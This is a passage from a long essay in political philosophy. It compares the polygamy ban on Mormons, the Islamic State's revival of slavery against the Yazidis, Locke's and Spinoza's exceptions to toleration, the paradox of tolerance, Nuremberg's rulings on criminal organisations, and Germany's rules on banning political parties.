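Alexander thinks the danger to the temples was decisive. Mormons believe that temple ceremonies are necessary for the salvation of the living and the dead. The 1887 Act spared buildings used only for worship, but in late August 1890 church officials heard that the government's receiver in charge of the seized property would try to take three temples because they were not open for public worship. Marriner Merrill, the president of one of them, wrote in his diary that the Manifesto seemed the only way to keep them.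 He added that the church considered temple work "of more importance than continuing the practice of plural marriage".

Both historians may be right about different decisions. The voting bills came before the private ban in June, while the threat to the temples arose between that ban and the public announcement in September. Woodruff also gave a religious explanation. In 1891 he said he would have let all the temples go, and gone to prison himself, if God had not commanded him to act.

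The criminal law still played a part. Woodruff's list of what the church would have suffered by holding out included prison for its leaders and for the heads of families. Because of prosecutions, he had himself spent time in hiding, and he later appeared in public with only one of his wives. The ban also gave the church a specific practice it could give up. If Congress had instead demanded that Mormons stop believing in Joseph Smith's revelations, they could not have complied and remained Mormons.

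Nobody knows whether steady prosecution of polygamists would have been enough without the wider penalties. Alexander thinks the church might have carried on with secret marriages in Mexico and elsewhere. The wider penalties clearly made the church act sooner, but they also harmed people who had obeyed the law. Idaho kept its exclusion even after the Manifesto, with a new oath that required voters to swear they had not belonged to an organisation that taught polygamy since the start of 1888. According to a newspaper report headed *Unconstitutional*, a district judge struck down this oath after a challenge by a Mormon whom a registrar had turned away.

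### The second Manifesto and the groups that split off

Secret plural marriages continued anyway. The historian Michael Quinn, in *LDS Church Authority and New Plural Marriages, 1890-1904* (1985), counts 24 occasions on which the church's top leaders publicly denied that new plural marriages were taking place. A hostile newspaper estimated in 1910 that there had been about 2,000, while the historian Kenneth Cannon listed 150 in 1983. Some couples married in Mexico or Canada, where polygamy was also illegal. Many men who already had several wives stayed with them, and one apostle said that only prison would keep him from his.

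New plural marriages among Mormons became a national scandal after Utah sent the apostle Reed Smoot to the US Senate in 1903. Smoot had only one wife, but senators held hearings on whether he should keep his seat. In April 1904 Joseph F. Smith denied in his *Official Statement*, known as the second Manifesto, that the church had approved any of the new marriages. The *Church History Topics essay on post-Manifesto polygamy*, published by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, explains that from then on members who entered new plural marriages could face excommunication.

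The church now enforced the ban, and it could find offenders more easily than federal officers could. Two apostles lost their positions in 1906. Quinn also tells of Nephi Morris, a local leader whose sister had entered a plural marriage in 1901. In 1911, Morris excommunicated a man for marrying plural wives the year before.

Some believers refused to stop and became known as Fundamentalist Mormons. One of their early leaders, Lorin Woolley, called the Manifesto a "covenant with death". The fundamentalists claimed that John Taylor, Woodruff's predecessor, had authorized certain men in 1886 to continue plural marriages independently of the church, and that the Manifesto therefore did not bind them. Such groups still exist.

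In 1885, Mormons who would later accept monogamy and those who would later become Fundamentalists professed the same creed. A judge who permanently excluded them all for that creed would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

### When a general ban is aimed at one faith

Waite's distinction leaves a loophole, because a government that dislikes a religion can ban its rituals without mentioning the religion. Two later Supreme Court cases help identify such laws.

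*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) concerned two members of the Native American Church who lost their jobs at a drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon because they took peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a religious ceremony. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against the men because Oregon banned peyote for everybody. Justice Antonin Scalia, who quoted *Reynolds*, wrote for the majority that believers must obey a neutral law that applies to everyone, even if it forbids something their religion requires.

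Scalia acknowledged that small religions would be at a disadvantage under this approach. Legislators tend to make exceptions for practices that they and their voters know. During Prohibition, for example, Congress exempted wine for religious ceremonies. A neutrally worded rule can therefore favor popular faiths through its exceptions.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993). The church practised Santería, an Afro-Cuban religion whose rites include animal sacrifice. When the church announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city council passed ordinances against ritual killing, arguing that they protected animals and public health.

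Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the ordinances did not affect hunting, fishing, pest control or kosher slaughter, so hardly anyone except Santería worshippers could break them. They also forbade more than the city's stated aims required. If carcasses were a health risk, the city could have regulated their disposal regardless of who killed the animals. The Court unanimously ruled against the city.

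Unequal effect alone does not show that a law is aimed at a religion, because every ban most affects the people who want to do what it forbids. A more revealing test is whether the law also covers people who cause the same harm for other reasons. Hialeah's ordinances mostly did not, while Oregon's ban on peyote did.

The 1862 ban on bigamy probably passes this test too. Congress plainly had Utah in mind, but every state already punished bigamy, and the ban applied whether or not a man took a second wife for religious reasons. Kennedy cited *Reynolds* as a case in which a law burdened one religion for reasons other than hostility towards it.

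The 1887 Act, which dissolved one church by name, clearly fails. *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints*, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, notes that people now regard the Act as a violation of the First Amendment.

Idaho's law is a less obvious case because it did not name the Mormons. It covered any organisation that encouraged polygamy "or any other crime defined by law". In practice, though, it targeted one church and punished members who had committed no crime. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the Supreme Court said that *Davis v. Beason* was no longer good law insofar as it allowed a state to deny people the vote for advocating a practice.

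### Why polygamy was a comparatively easy case

No peremptory norm forbids polygamy, and many countries allow it. The Human Rights Committee said in 2000 that polygamy violates the dignity of women and that states should abolish it, but few people would class it with genocide or slavery. In 2020 Utah reduced bigamy between consenting adults to a minor offence. The United States could therefore tolerate waiting decades for the church to change. If the church had practised human sacrifice, more people would have died with each year of waiting.

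The church valued much besides polygamy, including its temples, its missionary work and the prospect of governing Utah as a state. Its remaining value was therefore high, and Merrill comes close to making that calculation in his diary entry. The penalties worked so well because the government could threaten things that the church valued more than plural marriage. The government had less leverage over the Fundamentalists, who broke with the church rather than give up the practice.

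## The Islamic State's revival of slavery

The Islamic State, a Sunni jihadist group also known as ISIS, claimed religious authority for slavery, a far worse practice than polygamy. In June 2014 it declared a caliphate, a state under a single Muslim ruler, across parts of Iraq and Syria. Two months later it attacked a religious minority and killed or enslaved thousands of people. It published an argument from scripture for doing so.

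### The attack on Sinjar

Most of the world's Yazidis lived in Sinjar, a region of northern Iraq. Their faith accepts no converts, and their neighbours have persecuted them for centuries, partly because they falsely believe that Yazidis worship the devil. *They came to destroy* (2016), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, gives a detailed early account of the Islamic State's attack, based on 45 interviews with survivors, smugglers, medical staff and others.

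Early on 3 August 2014, hundreds of fighters entered Sinjar from several directions. Many of the Kurdish troops guarding the region had reportedly withdrawn, and nobody had told the villagers to leave. Tens of thousands of Yazidis fled up Mount Sinjar, where the fighters cut them off from food and water in temperatures above 50°C. Hundreds died before Syrian Kurdish forces, helped by American air strikes, opened a way out.

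The fighters captured thousands more in the villages and on the roads. They separated the men and the boys over about 12 from everyone else and killed those who refused to convert to Islam. They forced the converts to work, and in the spring of 2015 the group apparently decided that the conversions were false and took the men away again. The commission could find out little about what happened to them afterwards.

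The group treated women and girls aged nine and over as property. It offered 80% of them for sale to its fighters and kept the rest for its military bases. A Committee for the Buying and Selling of Slaves ran the markets, and one notice required sealed bids. Buyers paid between $200 and $1,500. They raped and beat the women, and could resell them, give them away or leave them to an heir. Boys from the age of seven went to camps where instructors taught them the group's version of Islam and trained them to fight.

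In June 2016 the commission estimated that the group still held more than 3,200 women and children. After the attack, Sinjar's whole Yazidi community of 400,000 had fled, been captured or died. Amnesty International (2021) put the number of people killed at over 5,000 and said that more than 2,800 women and children were still captive or missing seven years later.

The commission concluded that this was genocide. The Islamic State had left Sinjar's Arab villagers in their homes, and it let Christians stay in its territory if they paid a tax, but it did not allow anyone to live there as a Yazidi. Investigators usually have to infer an intent to destroy a people from what the killers did, but in this case they could also read the group's own explanation of its actions.

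### The group's argument for slavery

In October 2014 the Islamic State's English-language magazine, *Dabiq*, published "The Revival of Slavery Before the Hour", meaning before the Day of Judgment. Before the attack, according to the article, the group asked its students of Islamic law whether the Yazidis were polytheists by origin or Muslims who had abandoned their faith. This mattered because, by the article's account, most jurists hold that women who have left Islam must repent or die and can't be enslaved. The students decided that the Yazidis had never been Muslims. The group therefore held that it could enslave the women, and that the Yazidis could not pay a tax for their safety as Jews and Christians could.

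The article also cites a saying of Muhammad that one sign of the approaching Day of Judgment will be that "the slave girl gives birth to her master". Some medieval commentators looked for a figurative meaning because slavery was too common in their time to be a sign of anything. According to the article, the literal meaning became much more plausible once Muslims had abandoned slavery and then revived it. The article also argues that men who can't afford to marry are tempted into sin, and that owning a concubine would give them a lawful alternative.

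The Islamic State described slave-owning as permitted rather than as a duty. The article says that Yazidi women "could be enslaved", and nowhere suggests that a man who owns no slaves has sinned. A pamphlet that the group issued on the treatment of captives uses similar language. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas (2019) quotes passages containing questions about what is "permissible", answered with the opinions of scholars.

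However, the group required Muslims to believe that slavery was permitted. The article calls the enslavement of unbelievers' families a firmly established part of Islamic law and warns that any Muslim who denies or mocks this has left Islam. The group also plainly wanted more slavery. The article quotes its spokesman promising Western enemies that if his generation did not reach Rome, a later one would, and that it "will sell your sons as slaves at the slave market".

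The commission went further and wrote that the group considered its abuse of the Yazidis "mandated" by religion. That description fits the attack as a whole better than it fits the slave markets. The article begins with the claim that the Yazidis' "continual existence to this day is a matter that Muslims should question", because God will ask them about it. It then quotes a verse commanding believers to kill or capture polytheists unless they repent. By this reasoning, ending the Yazidi religion was close to a required act, and enslavement was one permitted way to do it.

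The doctrine also restrained the fighters in some ways. Dozens of armed young men guarded hundreds of captive women at the holding sites in Tel Afar and Mosul, but the commission found no mass rape there, because fighters had to buy a woman before they were allowed to rape her. The commission took this as evidence that the group tightly controlled most of its members. If so, they might also have obeyed a ban on slavery from their leaders.

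### What Muslim scholars replied

On 19 September 2014, about three weeks before the article appeared, Muslim scholars sent an *Open Letter* to the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to the abstract of *Delegitimizing ISIS On Islamic Grounds*, the letter had 126 signatories, who argued almost entirely from Islamic sources.

The scholars first disputed the classification. They counted the Yazidis among the Magians, an old Persian religious community that Muhammad had told Muslims to treat like Jews and Christians. Even if that was wrong, they added, some early authorities had also allowed idol worshippers to pay the tax. The Yazidis had never fought the Islamic State or any other Muslims, so the scholars saw no grounds for holy war against them. They called the killings "abominable crimes".

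The scholars wrote that Islam had aimed to abolish slavery from the start. They cited verses that praise freeing slaves, and reported that Muhammad had freed all of his own. Muslims had agreed for over a century that slavery was forbidden, and every Muslim country had signed treaties against it. The Quran commands believers to keep their agreements, so reviving slavery broke a religious obligation as well as a legal one.

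The scholars' appeal to recent consensus is stronger than their appeal to history. Islamic law allowed slavery for more than a thousand years, and the jurists whom the magazine quotes did discuss how to divide captives. A reader relying only on medieval law books could find much support for the Islamic State's position. The scholars' case depends on the view that a later consensus and a signed treaty can forbid what those books allowed.

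### Keeping the texts and giving up the act

Believers can fairly easily give up a practice that their religion permits but does not require. A Muslim who never owns a slave breaks no commandment and doesn't have to say that any verse is false. Mormon leaders had a harder task because they had taught that plural marriage was a commandment, and they relied on new revelation to set it aside.

The scholars mentioned a pact that Arab tribes had made before Islam, which Muhammad said he would still honour if called on to do so. On this reasoning, believers can make binding agreements with people of other faiths, and keeping those agreements then becomes part of their religion. IslamOnline, a website that answers questions about Islamic law, similarly treats the international abolition of slavery as consistent with Islam's aims.

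Even a command can fall out of use if its conditions are strict enough. The letter calls the physical punishments fixed in the Quran "unquestionably obligatory", but argues that the required proof makes them extremely difficult to carry out. It also notes that Umar, the second caliph, suspended them during a famine.

*ISIS, Slavery, and Islamic Abolitionism* (Al-Azami, 2015) points out that the overwhelming majority of Muslims today reject slavery. It also cites an argument from *The Economist* that a "hyper-literal" reading of scripture would commit Jews and Christians to slavery as well.

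A judge who excluded people because their religion's scriptures allow slavery would exclude the Islamic State, the scholars who condemned it, and a large part of humanity. The Islamic State differed in reading those scriptures to mean that slavery was still lawful and that Muslims ought to bring it back. If anyone is to judge doctrines at all, it makes more sense to judge a movement's reading of its scriptures than the religion it belongs to.

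That would still require someone to decide what a movement teaches and who accepts the teaching. The scholars warned against a version of this mistake within Islam. The Islamic State often declared other Muslims to be unbelievers, and the scholars replied in their letter that nobody may do this to a whole group, because "disbelief applies only to individuals depending on their deeds and intentions".

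### Trials and sanctions

When the commission reported in 2016, it knew of no state that had taken concrete steps to prosecute members of the Islamic State for genocide. The first conviction came on 30 November 2021 in Frankfurt. According to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*, the defendant was an Iraqi who ran an Islamic State office in Syria. In June 2015 he bought a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter. He later tied the girl up in the sun, and she died from the heat. The court sentenced him to life in prison and ordered him to pay the mother €50,000.

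The defendant, Taha al-J., had owned two slaves, which could count as genocide only if he meant to help destroy their people. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld his genocide conviction in 2022, although it dropped some lesser charges. The judges reasoned that the organised enslavement of women and girls, especially together with religious re-education, "served to destroy" the Yazidi minority, according to a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law. The crime was still something the defendant had done, though the group's doctrine helped to show why he had bought the slaves.

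Two further cases reached a verdict in 2026. In March a Paris court gave a life sentence to Sabri Essid, the first French citizen to be convicted of genocide, according to FIDH's *French ISIS member Sabri Essid convicted of genocide and crimes against humanity* (2026). ICTJ's *French Jihadist Sentenced to Life in Jail Over IS Group Genocide* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying that Essid had joined a network "repeatedly buying and reselling" Yazidis. Essid was not in court and is probably dead. In July a Munich court convicted an Iraqi couple of genocide for enslaving two Yazidi girls, aged 5 and 12. The husband received a life sentence and the wife nine and a half years, according to Syriac Press' *German Court Sentences Former ISIS Couple for Genocide and Crimes Against Yezidis* (2026).

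These trials apply a conduct rule, but they came years too late for the people in Sinjar. In August 2014, soldiers and aircraft, rather than the law, saved the Yazidis on the mountain. Survivors were still giving evidence in November 2026, when a "truth commission" met in Berlin. One of them, Ardawan Abdi, told AFP about being locked up for seven months at the age of 14 (*'I cannot forget'*, 2026).

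Governments also acted against the Islamic State as a whole. In 2015, the UN Security Council called it "a global and unprecedented threat to international peace and security". The Council's sanctions require every state to freeze the assets of the group and its listed supporters, deny them weapons, and prevent the supporters from travelling.

Sanctions come closer to an exclusion rule, because they can apply to someone who has never met a Yazidi. A shopkeeper in another country who sends the group money may lose access to a bank account. But the sanction is for the payment, and a shopkeeper who merely agrees with the magazine article doesn't qualify for the list. Idaho's test oath punished Mormons for belonging to a church that taught a crime, whatever they did themselves. The case for acting against people who funded the Islamic State is much stronger, because the group itself ran the slave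 markets.

### What a law-abiding Islamic State would have kept

If the Islamic State had agreed in 2014 to give up only slavery, it would have lost a source of income and a reward for its fighters, but it could have kept its territory, its courts and its form of worship. Its members could have gone on believing that slavery was lawful, because their doctrine condemned people who denied this but did not require anyone to own slaves. This would probably have left the group with much of what it valued.

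But peremptory norms forbid much more than slavery. To comply with all of them, the group would have had to let the Yazidis live as Yazidis, stop murdering prisoners and give up conquest, a far greater sacrifice than giving up slavery. In the same issue of the magazine, an article on earning a living disparages farming and tells believers to live by holy war and by what they take from their enemies. In a footnote, the article concedes that farming is permissible, but says the message is that a believer takes the crops of unbelieving enemies instead of devoting his life to growing his own.

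Without war and plunder, the Islamic State's followers would have been a strict religious community that prayed, dressed by its own rules and waited for the last battle. Many ultraconservative Muslims already live much like this, and the Islamic State despised Muslims who stayed out of the fight. There is a good case that a group that gave up war and plunder would have been a different movement under the same name. Katsafanas suggests that fanatics typically feel their values are under threat as long as other people reject them. Such members would probably have left to start again elsewhere, as the Fundamentalist Mormons did over polygamy, a much less violent practice.

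Still, a movement can lose nearly everything it stands for while many of its followers lose much less. Katsafanas argues in *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment* that a fanatical group is not the same as a group of fanatics. If neo-Nazis formed a knitting club and only knitted there, every member would be a fanatic, but the club would not be a fanatical group. A fanatical group can also include people who are not fanatics, and he does not claim that every member of the Islamic State is one. The commission noted that fighters could also be after territory, money or sex. Some people in the group's ranks were its victims, such as the Yazidi boys it took from their mothers and sent into battle. A rule that excluded everyone who had fought for the group would exclude these boys too.

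It makes sense to refuse the Islamic State a share of the future as an organisation, but to admit its former followers one at a time if they have committed no crimes and commit none afterwards. They could go on believing that slavery is lawful as long as they left other people free. They could still regroup, so someone would have to watch for a new organisation with the same plans.

Checking what each person has done is also slow and can fail badly, as it did with the couple in the Munich case. Before leaving Iraq in late 2017, they handed the two girls over to other members of the Islamic State, who kept them as slaves. The couple applied for asylum in Germany as ordinary refugees, and the police arrested them in April 2024, more than six years after they had left Iraq.

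## Locke's exceptions to toleration and beliefs that undermine promises

The Muslim scholars who condemned the Islamic State argued that the Quran commands believers to keep their agreements, including those with people of other faiths. A conduct rule depends on a duty like this one, because it gives people who believe in slavery a share in return for promising not to enslave anyone. Others can rely on that promise more easily if those who make it think it binds them.

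Suppose a sect teaches that promises to outsiders do not count. Its members can sign the same agreement as everyone else, but the others can infer very little from their signatures about what they will do. Holding this belief isn't a forbidden act, and the members may never break a promise. The belief still weakens a main argument for ignoring beliefs, that people can think what they like and keep the rules anyway.

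In *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke made one of the best-known arguments that governments should not interfere with people's beliefs. But he also listed several groups that no government should tolerate, partly because he thought nobody could trust their promises.

### Why Locke would leave belief alone

Locke thought that people form governments to protect their lives, liberty and possessions, and that a neighbour's religious opinions threaten none of these. A Catholic who believes that the bread at Mass is really the body of Christ harms nobody. Locke considered this belief false and absurd, but he did not think the law should correct it.

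Locke also thought that the law couldn't correct false religious belief. People can't believe something just because an official orders them to, so a law that requires belief can only make them pretend. And if one ruler may use force against false religion, so may rulers who are wrong about which religion is false. Locke argued that if the government of Geneva may violently suppress people it regards as idolaters, another government may do the same to Protestants.

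Locke treated religious acts differently, drawing much the same line as Chief Justice Waite did in the Mormon case two centuries later. A congregation may not sacrifice infants, because killing infants is illegal outside worship too, but it may sacrifice a calf, because anyone may kill his own calf at home. If disease had made cattle scarce, the government could forbid all slaughter for a while, and worshippers would have to obey. Hialeah's ordinances against animal sacrifice would fail this test.

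Locke blamed oppression for most religious revolts, while many of his contemporaries believed that dissenting congregations bred rebellion. He argued that if the law stopped people with black hair or grey eyes from trading, raising their own children or getting a fair trial, they would soon be as dangerous to the government as any persecuted sect. He expected dissenters to defend a government that gave them equal rights.

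### The people Locke would not tolerate

Locke's exceptions begin with sects that claim special privileges. He wrote that no church openly teaches that its members may break their promises, because that would alarm the authorities, but that some teach it indirectly by saying that believers need not keep faith with heretics. Since the church decides who is a heretic, its members may break their word to anyone it chooses. Locke was equally suspicious of the doctrines that a king loses his crown when the church excommunicates him, and that worldly power belongs by right to the godly. He warned that people who teach such things want toleration only until they are strong enough to seize the government and their neighbours' property. He also refused toleration to anyone who would not teach the duty to tolerate others in matters of religion.

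Locke also would not tolerate a church whose members put themselves in the service of a foreign prince. His example is a Muslim who claims to be loyal to a Christian government but owes blind obedience to the mufti of Constantinople, who obeys the Ottoman emperor. A government that tolerated such a church would let a foreign ruler recruit soldiers on its territory. Readers have usually taken this to be about Catholics, since the pope then ruled a state in central Italy.

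Finally, Locke excluded atheists, because promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". He assumed that people who fear no divine punishment will not keep their word. He added that those who reject all religion can't claim toleration in its name. This second argument is weak even on Locke's own terms, because he had argued that governments exist to protect people's lives and property and have no authority over their souls, a limit that protects atheists as well as believers.

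### Spinoza's test for seditious opinions

Nineteen years earlier, the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza had argued in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that people in a free state may think what they like and say what they think. He too made an exception, for seditious opinions. In his account, people form a state by agreeing to give up the right to act purely on their own judgment, and an opinion is seditious if by its nature it nullifies that agreement. His examples include the views that the government has no rights over a person, that people ought not to keep promises, and that everyone should live as they please.

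This test is narrower than Locke's list because it depends on the content of an opinion. The opinion that promises do not bind fails the test, but atheism passes, since an atheist can consistently believe that promises bind. The historian Mark Goldie, in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, accordingly describes Spinoza and Bayle, another philosopher of the time, as more inclusive than Locke.

Spinoza wrote that people with seditious opinions are dangerous less because of the opinions than because of "the deeds which they involve". But a philosophy student may conclude that no promise ever binds and still pay her rent on time. Spinoza thought that holding such a theory already broke the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same chapter that loyalty should be judged by actions alone.

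Spinoza's own theory of promises comes close to failing the test. He argued that someone who promises his goods to a robber may break the promise if he can get away. He said the same of someone who freely promises to fast for twenty days and then realises that it would seriously harm him. He thought a promise was valid only as long as keeping it was useful. He avoided the awkward conclusion by distinguishing life without a government from life under one. Citizens have handed their power to the state, and the fear of punishment gives them a reason to keep their word.

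### What Locke got wrong

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who had moved to Rotterdam, challenged the claim about atheists before Locke published it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle*, he raised the possibility of a virtuous atheist, and of a whole society of atheists, in his book on comets, first published in 1682. Many readers were outraged, and Bayle defended himself in *Clarifications*, a set of essays he added to his historical dictionary in 1702.

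Bayle pointed out that fear of God is only one reason people behave well. They also want praise, dread disgrace and fear the courts, and some are decent by temperament. These motives are often stronger than religion. Bayle describes a soldier who has given up everything for his faith but will still fight over a trifling insult, and risk damnation, because he can't bear to look like a coward. Other believers sign creeds they reject to keep their property or stay out of prison. If Bayle was right, believing in hell doesn't guarantee an honest oath, and an atheist may have plenty of reasons to keep a promise.

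Bayle had asked the public for examples of atheist thinkers who had lived badly, and reported that nobody had sent any. But he counted only people whose atheism was on record in histories or their own writings, including Spinoza, and a handful of philosophers can't show how a city of atheists would behave. Later history is much better evidence. Most people in the Czech Republic belong to no religion, and they sign leases, repay loans and testify in court much as people do elsewhere.

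Locke had better grounds for worrying about Catholics. In 1415 a church council sent the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus to be burned at the stake, although King Sigismund had promised him safe passage. In 1570 the pope declared Elizabeth I of England deposed and released her subjects from their allegiance. In 1685, around the time Locke was writing, Louis XIV revoked the edict that had promised toleration to French Protestants.

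But these were decisions by popes, bishops and kings, and they are little evidence of what ordinary believers would do. Most English Catholics did not rebel against Elizabeth. From 1678 to 1829, the law kept Catholics out of Parliament by requiring members to make a declaration against Catholic doctrine. A Catholic who felt free to deceive heretics could have made the declaration and taken a seat, but the exclusion worked because Catholics generally refused. No pope has tried to depose a British monarch since Parliament admitted them.

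Rulers also don't need a special doctrine to break a promise. Louis justified breaking his by claiming that most French Protestants had converted, so the old guarantee no longer served any purpose, not by arguing that promises to heretics were void.

Locke was therefore wrong about how atheists behave, and wrong to assume that Catholics in general would follow a doctrine that some Catholic authorities had acted on. But his premise that some beliefs affect whether a person can be trusted is still sound. An outsider has good reason to ask for security before lending to someone who says that debts to outsiders don't count, but has no such reason when the borrower merely holds a particular view about the bread at Mass.

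A lender who cannot rely on a borrower's promise can ask for a deposit. Locke did not consider such safeguards when he concluded that governments should not tolerate people whose promises he thought nobody could rely on. An exclusion rule also overlooks safeguards if it denies a share to everyone whose creed is lax about promises.

Such a rule would also be unusually hard to apply. Locke's argument allowed toleration for Catholics who disowned the doctrines he objected to, and many Catholics in the eighteenth century insisted that their church had never been committed to them. In 1778 Parliament eased some penalties for Catholics who swore, among other things, that they rejected the doctrine that promises to heretics are empty. The oath was useless against the people Parliament was worried about, because someone who really believed that doctrine could swear it falsely with a clear conscience.

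### People who would not return the favour

Locke's refusal to tolerate people who reject toleration raises a wider problem, which Karl Popper called the paradox of tolerance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A society that tolerates even the intolerant may let them destroy it. Popper thought suppressing the intolerant would be unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed a right to use force if they refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

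John Rawls set a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). He argued that people may restrict a sect that denies others equal liberty only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger. He accepted that such a sect can't complain if others deny it equal liberty, because people may complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves. But he held that this doesn't give others a right to suppress the sect, because taking away someone's equal liberty without sufficient reason is unjust even if the victim can't complain.

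Locke's exclusion of atheists fails that condition. He was presumably sincere, but he offered a theory about motives and no evidence that atheists were plotting anything. Under Rawls's rule, a dozen people who published a pamphlet saying that promises to outsiders aren't binding would keep their liberty, but they would probably lose it if they had ten thousand armed followers and had started to break their agreements.

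A sect like the one Locke feared hides its plans until it is strong enough to win, so by the time its neighbours have good reason to be afraid, they may be unable to stop it. William Edmundson (2020), in *Tolerating the Conditionally Tolerant*, asks how a liberal society can live with groups whose own tolerance is only conditional without abandoning its principles. Courts have to judge how close the danger must be before they ban a political party.

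The philosopher Jonathan Quong offers a reason to act earlier. He argues that citizens who reject the equal freedom of others still have the ordinary rights of citizenship, but that those rights do not protect attempts to take away other people's rights. Members of the sect could vote, worship and get a fair trial, but they could not appeal to freedom of association to protect a club for defrauding outsiders. His position resembles the narrow reading of Article 30 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. However, it requires officials to decide what a club is for, and a hostile official could attribute a harmful purpose to almost any meeting.

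Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026), argues that intolerance of the intolerant is not a paradox. He defines tolerance as not interfering with people, and separates its levels using a framework he developed with Ben Kerr. First-order tolerance means leaving alone choices that interfere with nobody, such as which consenting adult to sleep with. Second-order tolerance means leaving people alone when they interfere with such choices. Someone can consistently accept gay couples and stop others from harassing them, because this combines first-order tolerance with second-order intolerance. It would be inconsistent for a man who harasses gay people to punish others for doing it.

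Popper and Rawls both treated restrictions on the intolerant as a compromise of tolerance. Godfrey-Smith thinks such restrictions can simply protect choices that a tolerant society already wants to leave free. He acknowledges that his framework doesn't settle how much a society should tolerate, and he warns that if higher-level rules exist only to protect choices at the base, they quickly become very intolerant.

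A government can stop a sect from seizing its neighbours' estates without being intolerant, because the sect is interfering with them. But Locke's exceptions also cover sects that merely believe they have a right to the estates, or that decline to preach toleration. These sects have not yet interfered with anyone, so a government that punishes their members for this is itself interfering with them.

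### Whether enforcement could replace trust

Spinoza's theory of promises suggests a way to deal with people who can't be trusted to keep their word. He wrote that nobody can fully rely on a promise "unless there is something behind it", so an agreement should leave anyone who breaks it worse off than if they had kept it. He admired Amsterdam, where people who entrusted goods to a fellow citizen asked only whether he was rich and whether he usually acted honestly. His religion made no difference in court. Presumably his wealth mattered because a rich man could pay compensation. Because a court would enforce the debt, the creditor did not have to care what the debtor believed about promises.

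The penalty also has to make up for breaches that nobody discovers. If cheating brings in 10 and the fine is 50, the fine deters a purely self-interested cheat only if he expects the authorities to catch him more than one time in five. People who feel bound by their word need less watching, because many will keep it when nobody is looking. If the members of a sect feel no such duty, the authorities have to watch them wherever they could profit by cheating.

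Penalties don't deter some people because they fear something else more. Spinoza noted that people avoid whatever they think is the greater evil. Locke worried about religious leaders who could threaten their followers with eternal fire, which is worse than any fine or prison sentence. To restrain people who believe such threats, an enforcer has to make the forbidden act impossible, for example by keeping weapons out of their hands. Irreversible acts such as massacres also have to be made impossible. Spinoza similarly argued that the law has to punish attempted treason, because after a successful coup it may be too late.

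The enforcer must also remain stronger than any party or alliance of parties, or a sect could wait until the enforcer was too weak to stop it. States have no such enforcer above them. Spinoza observed that they sign treaties but still take precautions against each other. Groups separated by interstellar distances might have to do the same.

An enforcer strong enough to restrain everyone could also rob everyone, and no stronger power could hold it to its promise to apply only the agreed rules. Locke conceded that when a ruler and the people disagree about the ruler's powers, there is no judge on earth between them. Relying on an enforcer therefore replaces much of the need to trust the sect with a need to trust the enforcer. That may be an improvement, since the parties can design the enforcer, inspect it and divide control over it, which they can't do with someone else's religion.

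The enforcer would also have duties to the sect's members. Thomas Mulligan (2015), in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance*, argues that a just government leaves illiberal ways of life alone if people choose them freely, but must guarantee basic rights and a fair chance to leave. A guaranteed chance to leave would also protect outsiders, because a member who decided that promises to outsiders are binding could leave and warn them of the sect's plans.

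## Party bans in Germany and Turkey

Rawls would let people restrict an intolerant group only if they had good reason to fear for their security. Judges who can ban a political party have to decide how strong that reason must be, often before anyone in the party has broken a law. Courts in Germany and Turkey have dissolved parties over what their leaders meant to do with power, so the rulings show how an exclusion rule works in practice.

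### Criminal organisations at Nuremberg

Before West Germany had a constitution, the Allies had to deal with the Nazi movement, which had already carried out its plans. At the Nuremberg trial of leading Nazis, the prosecutors asked the International Military Tribunal to convict individual defendants and to declare several organisations criminal. In 1946 the judges granted the second request for the Nazi Party's Leadership Corps (its officials, down to the heads of local branches), the SS, the Gestapo and the SD, the intelligence service of the SS.

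The judges refused in three other cases. The SA, the party's street fighters, had lost most of its influence in 1934, when Hitler had its leaders killed. The judges thought that its members had not generally taken part in the later crimes or known about them. They found that the cabinet had not really acted as a group since 1937, and that the top generals had never formed an organisation in the ordinary sense. Both groups were also small enough for courts to try their members individually.

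These declarations mattered because an Allied law made membership in a criminal organisation a crime in itself, with penalties up to death. The judges warned that this could cause great injustice, so they limited the declarations. A member of the SS was guilty only if he had joined or stayed "with knowledge that it was being used" for crimes such as the murder of civilians, or had taken part in them himself. The declaration did not cover men the state had drafted into the SS without a choice, unless they had personally committed crimes. Nor did it cover anyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939, or members of the SS riding units, the only branch the International Military Tribunal exempted. The judges also recommended that nobody receive a heavier sentence for membership than Germany's denazification law allowed.

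With these limits, the declarations came close to a conduct rule. The organisations had already committed murder on a vast scale, and the judges held members responsible only if they had knowingly and voluntarily belonged to them or had committed crimes themselves. Idaho had taken the vote even from Mormons who had no part in anyone's polygamy. The Nuremberg prosecutors never charged the Nazi Party's roughly eight million ordinary members, and the judges did not make it a crime to hold Nazi opinions. But a court can use this method only after the crimes have happened.

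### Article 21 of the German constitution

Hitler was lawfully appointed chancellor as the leader of the largest party in parliament, and within six months he had outlawed every other party. The politicians who wrote West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, in 1948 and 1949 wanted to be able to stop a movement like his earlier.

Under Article 21 of Germany's Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the country's existence. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), only the federal government, the Bundestag (parliament's elected chamber) or the Bundesrat (the chamber representing the states) can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. Six of the eight judges on the panel must vote for the ban. Until the court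 bans it, a party is legal, and officials may not treat it as banned.

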